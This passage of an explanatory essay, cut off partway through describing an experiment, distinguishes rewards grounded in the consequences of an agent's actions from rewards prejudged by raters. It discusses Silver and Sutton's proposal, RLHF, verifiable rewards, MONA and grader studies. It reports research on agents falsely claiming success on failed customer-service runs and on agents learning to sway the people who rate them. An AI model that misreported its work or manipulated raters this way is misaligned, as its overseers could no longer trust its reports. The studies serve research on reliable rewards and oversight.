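# Grounded rewards: what it means for a reward to measure the consequences of an agent's actions

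## Rewards, agents and the proposal to learn from experience

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high score, called the reward. In a board game the rules determine the reward, but outside games someone has to decide what to reward. A person can rate what the program did, or an instrument can record what happened afterwards. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, makes this difference central to a proposal for the future of AI. It calls ratings of an action "human prejudgement" and rewards that come from the environment "grounded", and argues that AI needs grounded rewards to go far beyond what people already know. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go-playing programs. Sutton, who once taught Silver, co-wrote the field's standard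 textbook.

One of their examples is an assistant whose user asks it to "improve my fitness". The assistant can read the user's heart rate, sleep duration and step count from a wearable device. It gives advice, which the user follows or ignores, and new readings arrive the next day.

### The parts of the problem

The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything else. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) counts even a robot's body, with its sensors and motors, as part of the environment. In the fitness case, the agent is the program that picks the next piece of advice, and the environment includes both the watch and the user.

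At each time step t, the agent receives an observation Oₜ (this morning's readings, or a message from the user) and produces an action Aₜ (a suggestion). The history, Hₜ = O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ, is the record so far. The agent uses a policy, usually written π, to choose an action given the history, and it learns by changing this policy. The environment then produces the next observation, Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ), where ε is the rule by which the environment responds and ηₜ stands for chance, such as a neighbour's party that disturbs the user's sleep.

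One of the agent's observations is the reward signal, the number Rₜ that it receives at each step and learns to increase over time. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. For the assistant, it might take the three readings every morning and return a single number. The goal is distinct from both. It is what the user wants, and a person who asks to get fitter may never have worked out what would count as success.

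An agent that grabbed the largest reward available today would give poor advice, so the usual target is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the assistant could persuade a reluctant user to take up running. The first day brings a reward of −1, because the user aches and sleeps badly, and every day after that brings +0.1. If the assistant stays silent, every reward is 0. With γ = 0.9, the return from running is −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, so staying silent is better. With γ = 0.99, the return from running is −1 + 9.9 = 8.9, so running is better. Only γ differs between the two calculations, so whoever sets it decides how much the user's future matters. Designers can also use a plain sum over a fixed number of steps, or the average reward per step, as Silver, Singh and colleagues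 note.

Since the return lies in the future, the agent has to estimate it. It does this with a value function, v(h), which is the expected return from history h onwards if the agent keeps to its present policy. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988, improves the estimate without waiting for the final outcome. After each step the agent compares its old estimate, v(Hₜ), with a slightly better-informed one, Rₜ₊₁ + γv(Hₜ₊₁), and moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one. If a month of running has usually led to better readings later, the assistant can raise its estimate after a good first month, before the later readings exist.

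### Human feedback and verifiable rewards

Most people have met reinforcement learning through chatbots, where the reward has often come from human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model already trained to predict human text. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the one they prefer. Raters can't judge every response that training will produce, so the developers fit a second network, the reward model, to the raters' choices. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and training adjusts the scores so that σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) is close to the probability that a rater prefers y to another response y′. The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, so equal scores mean a 50% chance and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Reinforcement learning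 then changes the language model so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, a response is an action, and the reward model is the reward function.

Silver and Sutton say that RLHF side-stepped value functions because human experts took the place of machine-estimated values. When a rater approves of a training plan, for example, their approval already includes a guess about how the following months will go. Many RLHF systems do train a value function, but it predicts only the score that the reward model will give at the end of the response, not what the user does next or how that turns out.

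A verifiable reward replaces the rater with a program that checks the output, typically giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In school-style mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with an answer key. In coding, it runs the model's code against unit tests, small programs that each check one behaviour. In formal mathematics, a proof checker confirms that every line follows from earlier ones by the permitted rules. These checks differ in strength. An answer key lets through a correct answer reached by bad reasoning, and unit tests don't cover cases their author forgot. A proof checker almost never accepts a false proof, but someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

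Silver and Sutton's main evidence comes from this kind of reward. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that human mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, and in 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that a model with the right incentives had developed advanced problem-solving strategies without being explicitly taught them. Both results come from domains where answers can be checked quickly and easily, but a fitness assistant has no such checker.

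### The case for learning from experience

Large language models learned from text that people wrote. In their 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton argue that most of the sources good enough to improve a strong model have run out or soon will. They add that human text can't contain new theorems and technologies, because these lie beyond existing human knowledge. A fixed method for generating synthetic data won't fill the gap for long, because a model that keeps improving will outgrow it. They want a source of data that improves as the agent does, and the agent's own interaction with its environment provides one.

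The claim about supply is weaker than the claim about discovery. Silver and Sutton write that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurement. Models have improved a great deal since April 2025, but through a mixture of methods, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from human text. The claim about discovery holds even if human text never runs out. A model may well combine known ideas into a new theorem, but something other than the existing text has to establish that the theorem is true.

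Silver and Sutton make the same point with history. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by testing hypotheses with experiments. Silver and Sutton expect an agent confined to human thought to become an echo chamber for the assumptions of its day.

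So they propose agents that would learn from a single stream of experience lasting months or years, unlike a chatbot, whose conversations are short episodes with little carried over from one to the next. These agents would act through computer interfaces and laboratory instruments as well as through conversation, and their rewards would come from the environment. They would also plan with a world model, a learned predictor of what each action would lead to. For instance, the fitness assistant could predict how the user's heart rate and sleep would change if it recommended a local gym, compare that with the predicted effect of recommending a health podcast, and correct the model when the real readings came in.

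Silver and Sutton say that none of the ingredients is new. In what they call the era of simulation, reinforcement learning agents mastered Go, chess and StarCraft, all closed problems with one exact reward. Those agents never progressed to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards. Language models could handle a wider range of tasks, and the field largely dropped the older approach, losing the ability of a program like AlphaZero to find strategies that no person had taught it. The era of experience is supposed to combine that ability with the breadth of language models. Silver and Sutton accept that agents that act alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to step in, and that agents that stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to interpret.

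Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed defended the position against a sceptical interviewer, Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital, in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast from the venture firm, which invests in them. Huang asked why synthetic data, meaning training examples that a program generates, could not take over when the internet is used up. Sutton called that "a big mistake". Javed said that a person still has to decide which synthetic data is good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. If you want a drone that steers by echolocation, he said, you must first find an expert who knows what the data should look like, whereas a drone that flies can collect its own data. Huang answered that many self-driving cars learned mostly in simulation and then needed only some adjustment for real roads. Javed replied that engineers had built those simulators and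 repaired them each time the real world differed, and asked why the agent shouldn't do the repairs itself.

Huang's example is a better objection than Javed allowed. It shows that engineers can provide the link to reality and still produce a working car, at least where the market is large enough to pay for them. AlphaProof also makes it harder to separate synthetic data from experience. Its hundred million proofs are machine-generated, which is what many people mean by synthetic data, yet Silver and Sutton count them as experience. The difference seems to be that a proving system outside the model could reject a bad proof. If so, the model needs something independent of it to correct its errors, and whether it has that depends more on the reward than on the quantity of data.

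Both men have since started companies based on these ideas. Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. The company intends to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 and aim to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power, according to Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. The 2025 paper had described existing technology as a sufficient foundation, but when Sutton announced the lab, he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" (quoted in BetaKit, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, 2026). Days later he conceded that he could not yet build his own proposed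 architecture, according to Hu (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*.

### Whether reward is enough

The proposal draws on an older and more general claim, the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which Silver and Sutton put forward in 2021 with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. It holds that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as the means by which an agent gets as much reward as possible from its surroundings. One of their examples is a squirrel whose reward is to keep hunger down. To do so, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. The squirrel develops abilities such as memory and bluffing without being rewarded for them separately, because it needs them to keep itself fed in a complicated environment.

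The 2021 claim differs from the reward hypothesis, which is about goals. The hypothesis is that all we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single received number, in wording that lecture slides from McGill University (2022) attribute to Sutton and Michael Littman. Someone could accept that every goal has a matching reward and still doubt that pursuing one reward would produce general intelligence. The 2021 claim is also stronger than the truism that a designer can train any behaviour by rewarding it. Silver, Singh and colleagues hold that the abilities appear without being rewarded separately, and they cite AlphaZero. Its reward was 0 until the last move of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and from that it learned openings, tactics and endgames that earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

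Go is a small world with perfect rules, so AlphaZero is only modest evidence about squirrels or people. But if the hypothesis is right, a fitness assistant rewarded only for step count might have to learn about the weather, the user's working hours, and how to encourage a tired person without annoying them, in order to raise the count month after month. It would become very capable, but its user might still end up with a stress fracture. Silver, Singh and colleagues suggest that the route to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal". That would help someone build a capable agent, but not choose a reward that serves a particular user.

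Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) raised an objection of this sort in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. They argued that a powerful agent that has to respect several things at once should not be based on a single number, and that designers should keep its objectives separate. If steps and sleep are added into one total, for example, enough extra steps can make up for any amount of lost sleep.

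Silver and Sutton (2025) cite the hypothesis only for the idea that even one grounded signal might be sufficient to produce broad capability if an agent optimised it very effectively. They acknowledge that pursuing one signal does not appear to give people a general-purpose AI they can steer, and they sketch a reward function that adapts to each user's goal and feedback. A footnote adds that the hypothesis may cover environments with people in them and rewards based on human feedback. If so, it gives no reason to prefer a step counter to a human rater, and the case for grounded rewards needs a separate argument.

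## What makes a reward grounded rather than prejudged

Silver and Sutton object to human prejudgement because people rate an action without seeing its consequences. In one of their examples, an assistant proposes a cake recipe. An expert who rates the recipe by reading it is prejudging it, whereas a grounded reward would come from someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty.

### Two definitions and a test

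Let h be the history before the agent acts, and let a be the action. A prejudged reward is a number J(h, a), computed only from the history and the action. A grounded reward is a number m(o), where o is what the agent observes afterwards, over the next minute or the next year. For the cake, J uses the recipe and what the expert knows about the guests, while m uses the guests' reports.

A good expert tries to predict those reports. If guests score cakes from 0 to 10, the expert's rating is roughly

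J(h, a) ≈ E_J[m(o) | h, a],

where E_J is an average taken with the expert's own probabilities. Suppose a recipe replaces half the butter with beetroot. The expert sees a 20% chance that guests will give it 8 and an 80% chance that they will give it 3, and so rates it 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4. If the cake in fact succeeds nine times in ten, the guests' average is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5. An agent that learns from the expert will drop the recipe for any other that the expert rates 5. An agent that learns from the guests will keep it.

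Researchers who train agents with live human feedback have known for years that people's ratings are forecasts. In TAMER, a trainer watches an agent and scores its actions, and the agent picks whichever action it expects to score highest, without adding up future rewards. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) notes that the trainer's scores can therefore stand for Q*, the return an action would lead to if the agent behaved optimally from then on. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), on teaching robots, contrasts an ordinary reward with human feedback, in which the teacher uses prior knowledge to account for long-term consequences. People can also give feedback often and almost immediately, whereas the environment's reward may be rare and late. However, *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) points out that people tire and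 make mistakes.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a training method from Google DeepMind, formally requires prejudgement for safety reasons. The agent earns an approval reward, which is an overseer's estimate of how much an action has improved future prospects. The estimate can come from human ratings, a hand-written function, another AI system, a prediction market or an entire research project, so a prejudged reward can be slow, careful and very well informed. But the overseer should avoid using the actual outcome of the agent's action.

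The definitions lead to a test. Keep the history and the action fixed, replace ε, the rule by which the environment responds, with a different rule ε′, and check whether the reward changes. If the oven runs cold, the same recipe gives a worse cake and the guests' scores fall. The expert's rating of the recipe stays where it was. (Someone might warn the expert about the oven beforehand, but that changes h, so a lower rating would prove nothing.)

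The test is needed because a reward's formula alone doesn't show whether the reward is grounded. In a world without chance, h and a completely determine the observation, so m(ε(h, a)) is a function of h and a, just as J(h, a) is. In the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) write the reward in any task as R(s, a), a function of the state and the action. To tell whether such a reward is grounded, you have to know whether a different world would have returned a different number for the same action.

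There is also a loophole if people are part of the environment, because the expert's rating then reaches the agent as an observation after the action. Any prejudged reward could be rewritten as m(o), where o is the number the expert typed. We can close the loophole by naming the effect that the reward is meant to reflect. If that effect is the taste of the cake, the expert's rating is not grounded in it, because the rating would change with the expert's opinions but not with the taste. A reward is always grounded in some particular effect, so calling it "grounded" is incomplete without naming that effect.

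A reward is also grounded with respect to a particular action. Suppose a coach sees how Monday's run went and then rates the plan for Tuesday. That rating is still a prejudged reward for Tuesday's plan, because the only consequences it draws on are those of Monday's run.

### Who reports, when, and on what

The phrase "human prejudgement" combines three questions: who or what makes the report, when they make it, and whether it is about the action or its effects. We can separate them using the cake example.

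| Report | Who or what reports | When | On what | Kind of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A baker reads the recipe and rates it | Expert | Before baking | Recipe | Prejudged |
| A program fitted to bakers' ratings scores the recipe | Program | Before baking | Recipe | Prejudged |
| A baker rates the recipe a week after the party, having heard nothing about it | Expert | After the meal | Recipe | Prejudged |
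| A guest eats a slice and rates it | User | After the meal | Cake | Grounded in taste |
| The baker eats a slice and rates it | Expert | After baking | Cake | Grounded in taste |
| A probe measures the moisture of the crumb | Instrument | After baking | Cake | Grounded in moisture |

Whether a reward is grounded depends only on whether it reports an effect of the agent's action. The reward models used in RLHF score responses without a person present, but their scores are still prejudged. A person's report of a headache is grounded in the pain, and Silver and Sutton accept such reports as rewards, along with reports of fatigue after exercise. Nobody can report an effect before it happens, but a report made afterward may still ignore the effect. A rater who is shown a simulated outcome is still working from a forecast.

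### Hard cases

A reward for winning a game passes the test because it is grounded in the result. If one of the winner's moves stays the same but the opponent replies differently, the result may change, and the reward with it. The two kinds of reward would have differed for AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues recount that the move baffled top players because it looked like a blunder, and that people understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A reward based on ratings made during the game would have taught AlphaGo to avoid the move.

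Unit tests also give a grounded reward, because the result depends on what happens when the program runs. If a library that the program calls changes, a test that passed yesterday may fail today, even though the program's text is the same. But the reward only measures what the program does on the inputs in the tests, which may cover a small part of what its users need. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that measured pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9% when researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, by a factor of 80. If a model reads the code and predicts whether it would pass, instead of running the tests, the reward is prejudged, even if the prediction is nearly always right.

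A working proof checker's verdict depends only on the text of the proof and the rules of inference. Validity is a property of the proof itself, so the verdict isn't a forecast. The reward is most accurately described as grounded in the formal system and in nothing outside it. Silver and Sutton treat the proving system as AlphaProof's environment, which is reasonable on this reading, since the same proof could fail under different rules. The reward also has the main benefit they want from grounding, because a checker will pass a valid proof even if every expert would have called it unpromising.

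The statement to be proved can be flawed. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 findings across five benchmarks for Lean, a widely used proof system. Some formal statements were vacuous, so proving them established nothing of interest, and others could not be proved.

Silver and Sutton also list measurements from a materials simulator among their grounded signals, but these fail the test as rewards for real strength. Suppose an agent proposes an alloy and the simulator returns its tensile strength, the pull that the metal can take before it breaks. The simulator would return the same number even if the real alloy had a weakness that the simulator's equations left out. The number is therefore a forecast of the real alloy's strength, made by equations instead of an expert. A laboratory machine that pulls a sample until it snaps would give a grounded reward. AlphaZero also learned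 in a simulator, but its reward was grounded because a simulated game of Go is a real game of Go.

The simulator's equations may rest on many experiments, and it can score alloys that no expert has an opinion about. An agent might well find a good alloy that nobody would have tried. It might equally find one for which the equations are wrong, and someone would have to make the alloy to find out which it was.

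A learned world model also produces forecasts. If the fitness assistant predicts that joining a gym will lower the user's resting heart rate by three beats a minute, and counts the predicted drop as reward, that reward is prejudged, because it stays the same whatever the user's heart rate turns out to be. A later reading of the actual heart rate can serve as a grounded reward. Temporal-difference learning combines measurements with forecasts in its target, Rₜ₊₁ + γv(Hₜ₊₁), where the reward Rₜ₊₁ can be a measurement but the value term γv(Hₜ₊₁) is always a forecast. An agent can therefore rely heavily on forecasts and still have a grounded reward, as long as measurements keep correcting them.

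An exam mark is a grounded reward for an agent that tutors the student, but a prejudged one for an agent that takes the exam. A student who learns less from the same lessons gets a lower mark, so the tutoring agent can treat the mark as a measured effect of its lessons. The examiner judges the student's answers, not the teaching. If an AI system writes the exam essay itself, the essay is its action, and the mark is the examiner's opinion of that action.

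For a thumbs-up given at once, the verdict depends on what the agent is for. A user who reads a joke and presses the button is reporting the effect that a joke is supposed to have. A user who presses it after reading a training plan has seen only the plan, and the click would be the same if the plan went on to injure them. That reward is grounded in the user's first reaction and prejudged as to their fitness. Silver and Sutton put "likes" on their list of grounded signals without drawing this line. (An agent may also learn to influence the person who presses the button, which is a separate problem.)

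The remaining kind of grader is a language model that grades a log of what happened. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, ran something close to the counterfactual test on such graders. At a simulated customer-support desk, a script handled 100 cases correctly. Mohammadi then made 300 faulty runs, each by changing one step of a correct run and replaying the rest. In 200 of these, the final reply to the customer was identical to the reply in the correct run, even when the desk had refunded the wrong amount.

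One grader, a model with 14 billion parameters, received only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on their type, but it flagged the matching correct runs exactly as often. It therefore scored zero on Mohammadi's measure, paired discrimination, which is the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of matching correct runs flagged. When the same model received the whole log and an instruction to check each step, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

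The test strictly requires varying the world's response while the agent's steps stay fixed, but Mohammadi varied the agent's hidden steps. In the runs with a wrong refund, though, the effect on the customer's money changed too, and the first grader's verdict stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model failed differently. It had the whole log but flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all of the correct ones, which shows that a grader can see the outcome and still give a verdict that doesn't depend on it.

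Logs from real agents are harder to grade, partly because agents describe their own work in them. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed 9,876 customer-service runs by agents from eight model families. In 616 of the 1,730 runs that failed, the agent said it had done the job. A program could detect these failures by comparing the final state of the environment with the state the task required, but language models that read the logs often missed them. Advani scored the language models by the probability that a grader finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a real one, where guessing gives 0.5. No combination of five graders and several kinds of instruction scored above 0.65, even when the grader also had the full task specification. The graders tended to follow confident wording in the agent's closing message, regardless of what had happened.

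Advani's graders included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now well behind the best models, so current ones may do better. But a good score in one trial wouldn't show that a grader will stay reliable during training, which keeps changing the agent and therefore its logs. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), a grader's error rates can depend on the logs it reads, so they may not carry over from one agent to another. A reward from a log grader is therefore grounded only as far as the log records the effects of the agent's actions and the grader's verdict matches what the log shows. Checking the database directly removes the need to rely on a grader's verdict.

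### Degrees of groundedness

A verdict can follow an outcome closely, loosely or not at all, and for simple rewards the difference can be put as a number. Take a reward of 1 or 0 that is supposed to show whether a result was good. Following Gupta and Joshi, let ρ⁺ be the chance that a bad result still earns 1, and ρ⁻ the chance that a good result earns 0. The average reward is then 1 − ρ⁻ after a good result and ρ⁺ after a bad one, and the gap between them is

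1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

A gap of 1 means the reward follows the result perfectly. A gap of 0 means the reward carries no information about the result, and below 0, bad results receive higher rewards than good ones. On a set of mathematics problems, a language model that checked answers had error rates of 33.6% and 16.2%, which leaves a gap of about 0.50. A rule-based checker on the same set wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a gap of about 0.90.

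Paired discrimination measures the same kind of gap on matched runs, and Mohammadi's experiment reports it under three conditions. For faults that left the reply unchanged, the 14-billion-parameter grader scored 0 when it had only the request and the reply. With access to every step, it scored 0.69 when instructed to judge only the reply and 1.00 when instructed to check each step. Even then, it was poor at noticing promises that the agent had invented in its reply. So a grader can be fully grounded in whether the refund was right while being barely grounded in whether the message was true.

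A reward can also follow its own measurement perfectly and still be far from what the user wants. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), a survey of robotics, gives the example of a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. A sensor can show that the gripper has closed without confirming a secure grasp. Even if every movement succeeds, the cup may still be dirty, so "cleanliness needs its own observable criterion". A reward for closing the gripper and a reward for removing the last of the coffee are both grounded, but the second measures something much closer to the goal. Similarly, the fitness assistant's reward could measure whether the user opened its message, how many steps they took, their resting heart rate, or whether they can now climb four flights of stairs without stopping.

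### Verifiable, outcome and intrinsic rewards

Several established terms overlap with "grounded", and people are most likely to confuse it with "verifiable". *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", replaced the reward model with a function v(x, y) of a prompt and a response. The prompt is the history and the response is the action, so v has the same inputs as a prejudged reward, though it isn't anyone's opinion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes these rewards as scores from checkers, executors or external tools, as opposed to people or learned reward models. This description specifies where the reward comes from, but not whether it measures the effects of the action.

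*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists game results, unit tests, proof checking and database lookups together as verifiable, but not all of them measure the consequences of an agent's actions. A game result depends on how the opponent responds to the agent's moves, whereas a database lookup only compares the answer with a stored record, so the answer's later effects can't change the score.

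Some rewards are both verifiable and grounded. *UI-Mate* (2026), a project on agents that operate a computer through its screen, gives each task a program that inspects the state of the environment. The program must return 0 in the starting state and 1 in the finished state. An agent that only announced success would leave the state unchanged and earn nothing. A reward can also be grounded without being verifiable, such as one based on a person's report of a headache, which no program can check.

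An outcome reward may assess the action itself rather than its consequences. In mathematics, where language-model researchers often use the term, the outcome is usually just the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on the final answer with feedback on the reasoning steps. The two gave similar rates of wrong answers, and feedback on answers needed less labelling, but getting correct reasoning as well required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. Both kinds of feedback assess the action, because the model writes both the steps and the answer.

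An outcome reward can come from a learned judge. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that such a judge gave better supervision than a program that checked final answers, because the program also rewarded right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Feedback on each step worked better than either. A process reward can also be grounded. For example, a robot could receive a small reward for each centimetre its camera shows the cup moving closer to the sink.

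Yu and colleagues define an extrinsic reward as one that comes from outside the agent and relates directly to the task, and an intrinsic reward as one that encourages generally useful behaviour such as exploration. In one common form of intrinsic reward, often called curiosity, the agent predicts its next observation and gets a larger reward when the prediction is further off. Curiosity passes the counterfactual test, since a different response from the world gives a different error. But it measures only how badly the agent predicted, so a fitness assistant rewarded this way might recommend a midnight swim to see how the readings change. The preference ratings used in RLHF, by contrast, are extrinsic and prejudged. Yu and colleagues classify rewards by source, mechanism and type of feedback, but not by whether the reward is assigned only after the consequences occur.

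### Whether choosing the measurement is also a prejudgement

Someone has to decide which measurements count towards fitness, such as heart rate but not hair length, and which should take priority when two conflict. A grounded reward may therefore seem only to move the human prejudgement one step back.

Choosing how to rank outcomes is a prejudgement, but only about ends. In his lecture slides, Sutton describes reward as "goals in terms of experience", and stating a goal leaves the means open. The average reward for an action is E[m(ε(h, a, η))], where η is chance. A person chooses m, which ranks outcomes, and the world determines ε, which gives the outcome of each action. In a prejudged reward, J(h, a), the person supplies both the ranking and a guess about ε. The expert who gave the recipe a 4 more or less ruled out beetroot, while the host who decided to judge by the guests' enjoyment left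 it open.

This reply works well when the measured quantity is close to the end itself, as with the taste of a cake or the pain of a headache. It works less well when the quantity is a means. Hardly anyone wants steps for their own sake. A designer who rewards step count has already decided that walking is how people get fit, so an assistant gets no reward for finding that its user would do better swimming. The reward still has the form m(o), but it includes the designer's judgement about means. A rough test is whether the user would still want the number to rise if it did nothing else for them.

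Choosing when to measure can involve a similar hidden judgement. If the assistant's reward depends on the user's weight after one week, a crash diet scores higher than any programme that takes three months to work. Whoever chose the one-week date favoured the diet without comparing the two methods.

Conflicts between measurements are different because they are about ends. A late run raises the user's activity and cuts into their sleep, so someone has to decide how much sleep the extra activity is worth. The reply allows for that decision but doesn't help anyone make it. More data would show how the run affects sleep and activity, but not whether the trade is worthwhile.

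Some goals also concern the action itself. A user may not want an assistant to lie to them, even if the lie gets them to go running. In one kind of fault in Mohammadi's experiment, the customer received the right refund, but the agent had skipped the eligibility check that the desk's written procedure required. Calling a message a lie, or a refund a breach of procedure, does not predict its effects, so no later reading of a heart monitor or a bank balance could replace that judgement. A reward of the form J(h, a) is appropriate for goals of this kind.

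## What is gained and lost by judging actions before their consequences

Some goals call for judging the action itself, as when a user doesn't want their assistant to lie. For other goals, Silver and Sutton write that judging actions in advance "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". MONA treats the same restriction as a safeguard, because an agent that learns only what people approve of is unlikely to learn harmful plans that nobody understands. Both views have some experimental support, but the experiments concern different failures.

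### The ceiling argument

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Training pushes the agent towards the actions that the rater scores highest.
2. Raters give low scores to some actions that would work better, because they don't see why those actions would work.
3. The agent therefore learns to avoid these actions.
4. So the agent can't do better than the best action that the rater would recognise as good.

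M(h, a) is the average grounded reward that action a would actually earn. The agent settles on the action with the highest rater's score, J(h, a), and the ceiling is the value of M for that action. In the cake example, the expert's low rating for beetroot leads the agent to bake a plain sponge worth 5 to the guests instead of a beetroot cake worth 7.5. The mistake matters only because it reverses the ranking of the two recipes. An expert who marked every recipe three points too low would do no harm, and random errors largely cancel out over many ratings, so a ceiling requires a persistent error about a particular kind of action.

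The claim about training is roughly right. RLHF adds a reward model and a penalty for drifting from the original model, but neither gives the agent a reason to prefer a recipe that raters dislike. Grounded rewards don't guarantee discovery either, because an agent that never tries beetroot gets no reports about it.

The claim about raters is more doubtful. Silver and Sutton cite no measurement of how often raters undervalue good strategies, and people can often recognise solutions they could not have produced. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, one of MONA's developers, says he often reads a research proposal and thinks someone should definitely do it, though he would not have come up with it himself. An agent trained on his approval might therefore become much better at research than he is.

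Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this point. Suppose a coach can't invent a better training plan, but can correctly predict how well things would go if the agent took one step and the coach then took over. An agent that always takes the step with the best predicted outcome will do at least as well as the coach.

For example, suppose a coach always prescribes running, which adds 5 points to a client's fitness each week, or 10 over two weeks. The agent suggests swimming, which adds 7. The coach would never have thought of swimming, but approves it after predicting that a week of swimming followed by a week of running would add 12. In the second week, the agent suggests swimming again and the coach approves it because it adds more than running, so the client gains 14 in total. Now suppose that a week of complete rest adds nothing but prepares the client for a week of sprints that adds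 20. The coach would follow the rest with running, so he predicts a total of 5 and rejects it. The agent can therefore do better than the coach would alone, but it can't carry out a plan whose first unfamiliar step helps only if a second one follows.

How well an agent can do with prejudged rewards depends on the rater's foresight. If the coach could predict how well the best possible continuation would go, the coach would approve the week of rest, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent would then find the best policy.

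Go gives some idea of how good that foresight is. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubts the usual account that experts took AlphaGo's move 37 for a blunder. Lee Sedol was away from the board when AlphaGo played it, and he thought hard about it when he came back. The commentators found the move unusual and weren't sure it was the best one, but they seemed to see some sense in it. Filan thinks a top professional might have rated it highly, while a strong amateur would not have.

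He finds better support for the ceiling in the openings that Go programs discovered. Some of those moves look bad until you work through the next ten moves, in a game that typically lasts about 200. He also proposed measuring the ceiling directly by training a Go program with a strong amateur's evaluations as its approval signal and seeing how far past the amateur it gets.

Raters can also learn. Silver and Sutton say that AlphaZero changed how people play chess and Go, so a master rating moves today would presumably approve of some that a master in 2015 would have rated poorly. But people came to value those moves because an agent whose reward was grounded in game results had already gone beyond the raters' judgment and won by playing them.

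### AlphaZero and AlphaProof as evidence

AlphaZero and AlphaProof, which both learned from grounded rewards, are the best historical evidence that an agent can go beyond human examples. Silver and Sutton say that AlphaZero discovered fundamentally new strategies and that AlphaProof learned to prove complex theorems in a way quite different from human mathematicians.

Silver and Sutton don't compare either program with a version trained on experts' ratings. These cases therefore show that grounded rewards can take an agent beyond human examples, but they don't show that ratings would have failed to do so. Both programs also got feedback on their results quickly, while a fitness assistant may wait months to learn whether a single training plan worked.

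AI systems have since proved much harder theorems, and computers have checked many of the proofs. A checked proof shows that the theorem is true, but not how the system learned to find the proof. A developer could train a model on human ratings and run the checker only once, at the end. Newer results therefore support grounded rewards only if the developer reports using the checker's output in training. AlphaProof meets that condition because it learned by interacting with its proving system.

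### Rating advice before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *RLHS*. They compared foresight feedback, which a person gives before learning how things turned out, with hindsight feedback, which they give afterwards. They built three advice tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. In the shopping task, a customer might want a television with 8K resolution. The shop has three televisions, each with a price and eight other features, and only the chatbot can see the full list. The customer asks it questions and then buys one television or none.

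The customer's utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacks the required feature. For a suitable purchase, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,250 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 scores 0.8.

The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 comparisons per task for training. With foresight feedback, it picked the conversation with better service as soon as the customer had decided what to buy. With hindsight feedback, it saw a simulated outcome before picking, such as whether the television had 8K.

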